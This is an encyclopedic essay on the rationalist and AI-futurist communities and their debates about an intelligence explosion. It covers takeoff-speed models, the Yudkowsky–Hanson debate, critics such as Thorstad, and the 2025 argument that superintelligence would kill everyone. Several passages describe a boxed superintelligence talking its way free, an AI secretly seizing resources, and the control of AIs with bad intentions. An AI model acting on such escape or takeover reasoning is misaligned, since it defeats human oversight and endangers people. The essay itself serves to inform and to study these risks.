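# Rationalist and AI-futurist communities: their beliefs about an intelligence explosion, their norms and their critics

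## Who the rationalists and AI futurists are

The rationalist community is a movement of people who want to reason better, most of whom found one another through the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, whose author now writes Astral Codex Ten. They draw on probability theory and psychologists' work on bias. Many of them also think that artificial intelligence could overtake human intelligence fairly soon, and that this could kill everyone. The community began online, but its centre is now the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members live and work together. AI futurists are a wider group of people who plan around advanced AI for various reasons. Some are transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and some are accelerationists, who want faster AI development.

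The idea of an intelligence explosion, which connects these groups, is older than any of them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

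"Singularity" is a looser word, meaning a point past which technical change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. People often use it for an intelligence explosion, but it could also describe a future in which humans gradually merge with their computers and no machine ever designs its successor. In 2013 a LessWrong user remarked, in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

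### From the Extropians to Lighthaven

The first organised group was the Extropians. Max More, an Englishman who had moved to Los Angeles to study philosophy, developed their ideas with a friend who went by Tom Morrow. According to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), their magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988 and their email list in 1991. Extropians wanted to remove what they saw as limits, including ageing, death and government. McClellan (1995) visited them for the London *Observer* and, in *The Tomorrow People*, described meeting people who had signed up to have their brains frozen and who hoped to copy their minds into computers. More proposed turning the oceans and the air into private property. The Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list, and More admitted that it was only just getting by.

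The notable members listed in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong; the economist Robin Hanson; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*. *A double feature on the Extropians* also includes Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, and describes them as the three people most likely to have invented Bitcoin. Hanson was already promoting a market in ideas, where people would bet on which claims were true.

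In 1996, at age 17, Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity". He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated in its tax filing that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. At first he hoped to speed up the creation of such a machine. Sometime between 2000 and 2003 he decided that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and safety came to dominate his work.

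The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. A separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the conference in December 2012. The two names were easy to confuse, so the institute gave up its own and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, as MIRI (2013) announced the next month. Its position has since turned right round. MIRI acknowledges that its founders set out to accelerate smarter-than-human AI, and it now argues that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development altogether until somebody knows how to make it safe. (Good's paper, oddly enough, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.)

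The blogs came out of the same circle. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about human error, and Yudkowsky became one of its two main writers. Most of the essays now called the Sequences, the community's founding texts on how to think, first appeared there. Yudkowsky then used his posts as the initial content for his own site, LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* reports that a test version went live in late February 2009 and that ordinary users could post from 5 March, so histories differ on which month the site began. Some of the early users came from SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence that dated from 2000. Others came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Four of MIRI's larger donors of 2013 told MIRI that they had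 first come across it through the story.

Some members wanted to teach the techniques in person, so they held a "minicamp" in the summer of 2011. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops in reasoning, grew out of that effort and announced its name in 2012.

LessWrong then declined. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of its most popular writers, opened his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, and Yudkowsky was busy with his novel. By 2015 activity on the site was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* also attributes the decline to the community's growth in person. Many core members now had friends and projects in the Bay Area to occupy them, so the drop in activity on the site did not mean the movement was shrinking.

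A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and in 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit with wider ambitions. It bought a former inn in Berkeley and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and resident writers. More than 600 people came there in 2025 for LessOnline, a festival for bloggers. In January 2021 Alexander opened Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, which he had closed. He still uses the blog to organise readers, and in late 2026 he asked them in *Open Thread 462* to press California's governor for a limit on the speed of automated AI research, a measure favoured by what he jokingly called "our conspiracy".

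### Neighbouring groups

Effective altruism is the movement closest to rationalism. Its members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good, and they devote their money and careers to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. The two movements developed together. Almost a third of effective altruists surveyed in 2014 had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but this was true of under a tenth of those surveyed in 2020. Many people belong to both movements, but an effective altruist can donate money for malaria nets without being interested in superintelligence, and some rationalists don't want to organise their lives around charity.

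Post-rationalists are mostly former rationalists who came to find the community dogmatic or felt that it neglected the parts of a good life that can't be measured. Many gathered on Twitter, where they go by TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter".

Accelerationists, or "e/accs" (from "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism), tend to agree with the rationalists that AI will change nearly everything, but they draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You* (2026), recalls that a conference called The Curve began two years earlier by bringing "the worried and e/accs" together for debates and a tabletop exercise. By its second year, he writes, the two sides had settled some of their differences and events had made others irrelevant. Mowshowitz is firmly among the worried, and an accelerationist might remember it differently.

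### Who counts as a member, and how many there are

The rationalist community has no formal membership. It has no roll and no creed to sign, and people who read the blogs daily may well refuse the label. The Extropy Institute, by contrast, had formal members, who in 1997 paid $30 a year if they lived in the United States. Rationalists have had to invent terms for people on the community's edges, such as "rationalist-adjacent". Alignment Forum's *Rationalist movement* quotes the person who coined that term, who meant it for people who agree with few or none of the usual positions "but still like going to our parties and reading our blog posts".

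The size of the community depends on what one counts. LessWrong had about 4.2 million visitors in 2025 by its own traffic statistics, while 588 people filled in its 2023 survey. The Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit has had about 64,000 subscribers, but subscribing takes one click, and for several years the forum hosted a thread for political arguments that attracted many people with no interest in rationalism. Astral Codex Ten's 2024 survey is more useful here because respondents were asked whether they identified with LessWrong. Of 5,981 people, 736 said they did and another 2,536 said "sort of". Counting both groups gives more than four times as many rationalists as counting only the first.

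Effective altruists have tried harder to count themselves. Their 2019 survey reached 926 people at the two highest levels of engagement. Various proxies suggested that this was about 40% of all such people, which implies a total of roughly 2,315. If the survey reached only 30% of them, the total would be nearer 3,100.

The two movements together have about 10,000 people by an informal estimate, or 20,000 including those who drift in and out. The estimate is a plausible figure chosen after looking over pledges, survey returns and subscriber counts, so it is good to an order of magnitude at best. Still, the community is small and widely scattered. *Meetups Everywhere 2026* (Skyler, 2026) announced autumn gatherings for Astral Codex Ten readers in more than 180 cities, but it invited anyone who read it, so it doesn't help in counting members.

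### Who pays

The organisations depend mainly on donations, and a few people who got rich from software and cryptocurrency have supplied much of the money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the first large donor. He led a drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and his foundation eventually gave $1.6 million.

Later donors gave far more. As of April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists Open Philanthropy as the largest named donor, at $15.9 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is second with $5.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is third with $3.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, has given $1.6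 million in his own name. He is also associated with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Alexander mentioned in *Open Thread 428* (2026), so his influence extends beyond his personal donations.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists only donors who agreed to appear. An anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is listed first, above Open Philanthropy. The list seems to run from the largest gift to the smallest, which would make this investor MIRI's biggest supporter ever.

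Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite stating "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed, and gave it several million more over the next few years. It also gave CFAR about $1.3 million in two grants in 2016.

Lightcone's finances have been less secure. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and Lightcone over $2.3 million, the Future Fund had given them $2 million, and Open Philanthropy had added $760,000. The Future Fund was the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone. Open Philanthropy then began to withdraw its support. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes two grants worth $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for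 everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and exploratory projects. Lightcone now relies mostly on individual donors. It set a goal of $2 million for *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, and one donation platform shows $1,457,155 raised.

### Kinds of evidence about them

Several kinds of evidence describe the rationalists and AI futurists, and each has a weakness. Their arguments for a fast rise in machine intelligence are public, but a careful argument can still start from a false premise. Their designs for friendly machines or better governments are mostly untried. Their written rules of discussion show how members think they ought to behave, which may not be how they do behave. Surveys cover only the people who choose to answer, who are probably the keenest members. Forecasts can be checked only once they fall due, and only if they were specific. Researchers who spend time in the community or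 its archives see a few places closely and have to interpret what they see. Accounts of groups that did harm rely heavily on court cases, journalists and former members, and cannot establish how common such harm is. Outside critics have no loyalty to protect, but they choose which texts to quote, and some of them judge the rationalists as part of a much larger bundle of ideologies, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL.

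## The argument for an intelligence explosion

When Good predicted an intelligence explosion, he didn't work out how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, or how long each one would take to build. Rationalists and AI futurists have argued about both ever since, without agreeing on either.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did the most to make the idea famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die, whereas humans can simulate the tests in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations even faster would outpace humans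 in a similar way, and it could use some of that speed to create still more intelligent machines. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later.

He also described how an intelligence explosion might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Chips would then become too complicated for anyone to design before they became powerful enough to think, leaving some very powerful hardware but no runaway improvement.

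Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also didn't expect anyone to be able to keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given some years of their own time, the readers would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

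Members soon began to criticize this. In an email discussion with Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney discussed the popular comparison that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. If that is right, there's no point in trying to predict anything past the Singularity. Yudkowsky eventually gave up on the word. On his website, he tells readers to forget "Singularity" and explains that the kind he works on, Good's idea of an AI that improves itself, has little to do with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip.

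### Why Yudkowsky came to fear it

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, advertised an essay that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to produce weapons that could sterilise the Earth, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first. Volunteers would write much of the code in the open. If American law got in the way, the project could move to Australia or even China.

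The young Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't worry that a superintelligence might be dangerous, because he thought he had proved that building one was right. He later reconstructed the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a confessional essay from 2008. It starts from the premise that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If it does, humans have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need something smarter to find it for them. Building a superintelligence is therefore right if anything is. The flaw is an assumption he hadn't noticed, that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and feel bound to do it.

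Yudkowsky recognised the flaw in his reasoning gradually. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised in 2000 that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life turned out to be meaningless. He decided that he owed such people a backup morality for the AI, which made him think for the first time about how a programmer would actually give an AI a goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that he believed would make an AI benevolent, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he later described keeping his plan after his reasons had changed as the danger of admitting a large mistake a little at a time.

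Yudkowsky broke with his earlier view in late 2002, while writing a science fiction story. The plot needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He saw that this device, human intelligence and natural selection all steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. An optimizer needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a ranking of the outcomes, and the ranking can be anything, however good the optimizer is at steering. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that, so far as it was coherent, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

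These are Yudkowsky's own recollections, and he warns that people who were there had already corrected him once, but the documents of 1996 and 1999 confirm where he started. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes how he then stopped and admitted that he wasn't ready to write code. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so anybody who insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky's critics draw a different lesson from the episode. The EA Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later conceded that the post should have either defended its claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or dropped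 it.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

By 2008 Yudkowsky was sharing a blog with Hanson, who thought that machine intelligence would transform the economy but saw no reason for one machine to take over the world. They argued about it at length that autumn, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is meant to be the sound of an AI taking off.)

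Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had heard of them. Despite this excellent head start, the team lost most of its funding and dispersed in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

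Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart missed what was new about self-improving AI. He distinguished between the things an optimization process has produced in the history of life, such as cats or steam engines, and the process itself, which is natural selection for cats and the human brain for steam engines. The products have grown more elaborate while the process has hardly changed. A few innovations, including sexual reproduction, writing and science, did improve the process, and each began a new epoch. But no inventor has ever used an invention to redesign their own brain, and Engelbart's mouse didn't change his neurons. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own code would be the first optimizer able to rewrite all of itself, so nobody should predict its growth by extrapolating from economic growth.

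He gave several reasons for expecting the change to be sudden. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over roughly five million years, whereas an AI that got access to enough computers could expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. One large mind may also be able to do far more than many small ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He thought the sharpest jump would come when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then improve every step in its own design.

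Hanson replied that if changes to the optimization process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. By his estimates, the three had effects of similar size. Yudkowsky also credited writing and science with the later epochs, which Hanson found implausible because few early farmers could write and what people wrote didn't help anyone farm. More generally, Hanson distrusted concepts invented for a single unprecedented event and preferred the theories of growth that thousands of economists had spent decades testing against data. Yudkowsky answered that all the economists' data came from humans, so they could learn nothing from it about what happens when somebody changes how the mind itself works.

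Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could show the other to be wrong, but they did find where they differed. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its few most important and least replaceable features, from its content, the many small modular parts that developers can copy or buy. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture. Hanson argued that if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. One project could leave everyone behind only through a long run of deep architectural insights, each giving just enough extra power to find the next. Hanson thought that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would be far too few. They would multiply its power about a million times, but an AI that began at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to overtake roughly ten billion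 humans. In AI research, he had seen the same few architectures recycled over and over.

Yudkowsky was usually taken to mean that an intelligence explosion would last a week or so, but he wrote that his argument would hold just as well if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that a project could keep the AI secret for that long.

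Even if no AI gets ahead of the others, AIs as a group might get ahead of humans and find it convenient to exclude slow, unproductive people from the system. Hanson had a better answer to this objection, which was that AIs would rely on property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to damage those institutions by robbing anyone. This is much less reassuring than the claim that no takeover could happen.

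Events since then have not neatly matched either man's expectations. Yudkowsky expected AIs to be general because he doubted that anyone could build a machine that could do biological research, for example, but could not learn many other jobs. The leading systems are general, and a few companies train them at vast expense. However, he also said it would count somewhat against him if programmers used huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it lacked the insight to improve itself. Although he considered this unlikely, large language models developed in much that way. A stronger test is still to come, because his analysis ruled out an AI that its programmers push past the smartest humans and that then keeps improving smoothly.

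### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute into a form that evidence might settle. He argued that everything depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better software, faster processors or more of them, and whether it can repeat the process.

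Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to more than one, the reaction grows without further help. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium doesn't try to get around obstacles and an AI might. But the example does show that growth depends on both the return on each round and the time a round takes.

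Yudkowsky then laid out three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", each round returns less than went in. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for a steady gain, so an AI might get back only the logarithm of the work it invests in itself. If it puts in 1,000 units, it gets back about 6.91. Reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915, where it more or less stays. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly more than enough to keep growth going, as they have been in the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up without any single AI mattering much. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", the returns are large and quick, because an AI can rewrite its software or get more computers without waiting for anyone to build a new factory.

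Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain apparently didn't become exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also relies on a blind process that started from ape brains, and engineers who start from silicon could find improvement easier or harder. Yudkowsky presented the paper as an open problem and asked each side to write down its curve so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence.

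### A simple model of growth

A single equation is enough to show why the returns matter so much. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of a system that works on improving itself, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^k

The left side is the speed at which intelligence is rising. The constant *c* sets the general pace, and the exponent *k* describes how strongly the speed depends on current intelligence. (Yudkowsky also used the letter *k*, but for the reactor's multiplication factor.) If *k* is 0, intelligence has no effect on the speed. If *k* is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed. In this example, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 a year.

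| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With *k* at 0.5, the system keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. With *k* at 1, every doubling takes about 1.4 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *k* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59, and infinitely many fit into four years. Any *k* above 1 fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, though that time can be long, such as 20 years when *k* is 1.1.

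After one year the three columns are nearly the same, and ordinary measurement error would make it hard to tell which one a real system was following. So a smooth record so far is weak evidence about what comes later.

The model reaches infinity only because of what it leaves out. It treats intelligence as one number. It holds *c* fixed, although *c* would have to cover chips, electricity, data and the time experiments take. It also holds *k* fixed, although the easy improvements presumably come first. It omits physical limits and competitors who might copy the improvements.

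Yudkowsky used similar mathematics in 2008. He imagined researchers who exist as software and run on the computers they design, so faster chips would make them work faster. If ordinary researchers improve chip speed exponentially, these researchers would drive it to infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that in practice dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the result is usually still exponential growth. He wrote that anyone can get runaway growth from a model by picking two of these factors and leaving out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky himself didn't trust such equations to predict the course of a takeoff, because he expected too many sudden jumps and bottlenecks, so he made only qualitative predictions.

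### Slow takeoff

Many members came to believe in a transformation without a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave this view its standard form in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is generally easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already change the world a great deal. By the time a superintelligence arrived, it would have much less of an advantage over the economy and armed forces, because other AIs would already have transformed them.

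Earlier definitions of slow and fast takeoff were vague. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about AI's future, quotes a test that Christiano proposed instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would require unusually fast growth. The world economy grows by around 3% a year and needs more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, which is faster than any large country has kept up for long. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because so much happens before superintelligence.

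*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail this test. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of output stays constant. After four years, total output is up by only about 26%. Halfway through the fifth year it is up by half, and the first one-year doubling begins. No four-year doubling came before it, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout. The EA Forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to measuring takeoff by output. It argues that people should care about the point after which they can no longer change the outcome, which could come before output has changed much. One commenter wondered if the share prices of companies such as Google might give an earlier signal.

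The test also depends on timelines. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AIs won't have time to double the economy first, and takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition no matter how smoothly the technology improves.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, where he then worked, Tom Davidson defined takeoff by the tasks AI can do rather than by output. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his central answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Scott Alexander, who had been calling such a takeoff slow, compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the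 slope is continuous but still dangerous. Assuming that AGI came by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months and about 20% to one of more than ten years.

### A software-only explosion

Factories and power stations take years to build, which is a good reason to expect AI to improve at a pace people can follow. Since 2025, much of the argument has therefore concerned software alone. The question is whether AIs that took over the research that makes AI programs more efficient could improve the software fast enough to produce an explosion, even with the same supply of chips. The plot of AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, depends on a feedback loop of this kind.

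In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson summarised their answer in a number called *r*. Each time researchers double the total effort they have ever put into software, its efficiency doubles *r* times. If *r* is 2, for example, efficiency quadruples.

The threshold is an *r* of 1. When AIs do the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each round of research doubles the total effort to date, which takes as much work as everyone has done up to then, so the work required doubles every round. If *r* is 1, the workforce doubles too, and each round takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples, so each round takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows by 41%, so each round takes 41% longer. In the growth model above, *k* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so an *r*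 of 2 gives the column that reaches infinity and an *r* of two-thirds gives the slow one.

Because *r* measures what researchers got for their effort, it already accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. Most estimates from past work on software are above 1, but some are below. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, and assumed that *r* would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The range, which they chose largely by judgement, is wide enough to include both a fizzle and an explosion.

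The usual objection is that AI research also needs chips, because researchers learn which ideas work by training models. In *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil argued that neither research effort nor computing power achieves much without the other, so a great many more researchers with the same number of chips would soon be held back by a shortage of chips. The estimates of *r* can't easily settle this, because researchers' supply of chips was also growing in the years covered. Some of the progress attributed to more researchers may have come from more experiments.

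How much the shortage would slow research depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing. Economists often model this with a formula in which output equals (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *C* is computing, *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one with the other. Small disagreements about ρ can lead to very different forecasts. If AI supplies unlimited labour while computing stays fixed, research doubles in speed when ρ is −1, speeds up nearly sixfold when ρ is −0.4, and speeds up about a thousandfold when ρ is −0.1.

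In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used spending and staffing data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily research labour can replace computing. Labour replaced computing easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson answers the objection that computing is a bottleneck by arguing that clever researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and abandon failures early. That is plausible up to a point, but nobody has yet shown how much progress researchers could make this way with a fixed stock of chips.

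### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has worked among effective altruists and become one of their more persistent critics, doubts the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving machines would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He argues that such a strong claim needs a lot of evidence and that its defenders have supplied little. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest component tends to hold up progress, that physics sets limits, and that even exponential growth in hardware has produced only modest gains in performance.

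For the first of these, Thorstad relies on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times in that period, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density, which corresponds to an *r* well above 1 in the software debate. Growth stayed exponential because the number of researchers didn't rise in step with the power of the chips, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's example shows that ideas get harder to find, but this alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

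His point about performance is harder to assess. In chess, exponentially more computing has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength. But chess ratings are themselves logarithmic, since every additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, and nobody knows the right scale for general intelligence. In 2008, when the subject had also come up, human players seemed to get steady gains in rank from steadily more study, and Yudkowsky suggested that brute search has poor returns while a mind that grasps the regularities of a problem has good ones. He presented this as a natural view but gave little evidence that an AI's research on itself would be like a human's study of chess.

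Yudkowsky had conceded that physics must impose limits, but he thought they were very far above the human brain. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. This counters the claim that physics would stop machines near our level, but it doesn't address Thorstad's objection that chip-makers are already running into limits.

Thorstad's argument about slow components has held up best, and it is in effect a more general form of the objection about computing power. He is also right that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers based his case on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this held at every step, an explosion would follow. Thorstad sees no good reason to think it holds for long, and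 the estimates of *r* can't establish that it does, because they come from a few kinds of software over a few decades. They are a reason to take a shorter burst seriously, though, and a burst that stopped well short of "orders of magnitude" could still produce AI more intelligent than humans.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

An intelligence explosion would be neither good nor bad in itself, so the claim that it would lead to human extinction needs a further argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present that argument to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die.

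Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the system has. Training it to behave well doesn't ensure that it has the goals its trainers intended. Evolution shaped humans to eat nourishing food and pass on their genes, but humans invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI would probably end up with similarly odd preferences, and if it became powerful enough to satisfy them, keeping humans alive is very unlikely to be the best way to do so. Even if it didn't hate anyone, it would want the matter and energy for something else, and it would win any fight over them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one, so humanity gets only one try. They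 conclude that governments should ban the development of such AI worldwide.

The book relies less on a fast takeoff than the arguments of 2008 did, and it claims that its conclusion follows however a superintelligence comes about. Several readers in or close to the movement thought the argument still needed a sudden jump. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), that the "one try" claim makes sense mainly if AI leaps from harmless to overwhelming, and that the book barely defends such a leap. If abilities rise gradually, people can study a series of flawed but survivable AIs and correct their methods. Scott Alexander was much more sympathetic, but he too found the book's illustrative story of a takeover needlessly dramatic.

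William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, argued that an AI can fail to want exactly what its makers intended without wanting anything that requires killing them. He also thought evolution a poor guide to AI training, because developers can test a system during training and change the training when they dislike the result, which evolution could not do. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that the danger is serious but puts more hope in AIs that are useful and not yet superintelligent. People might be able to control these AIs, even if some of the AIs had bad intentions, and use them to do much of the safety research.

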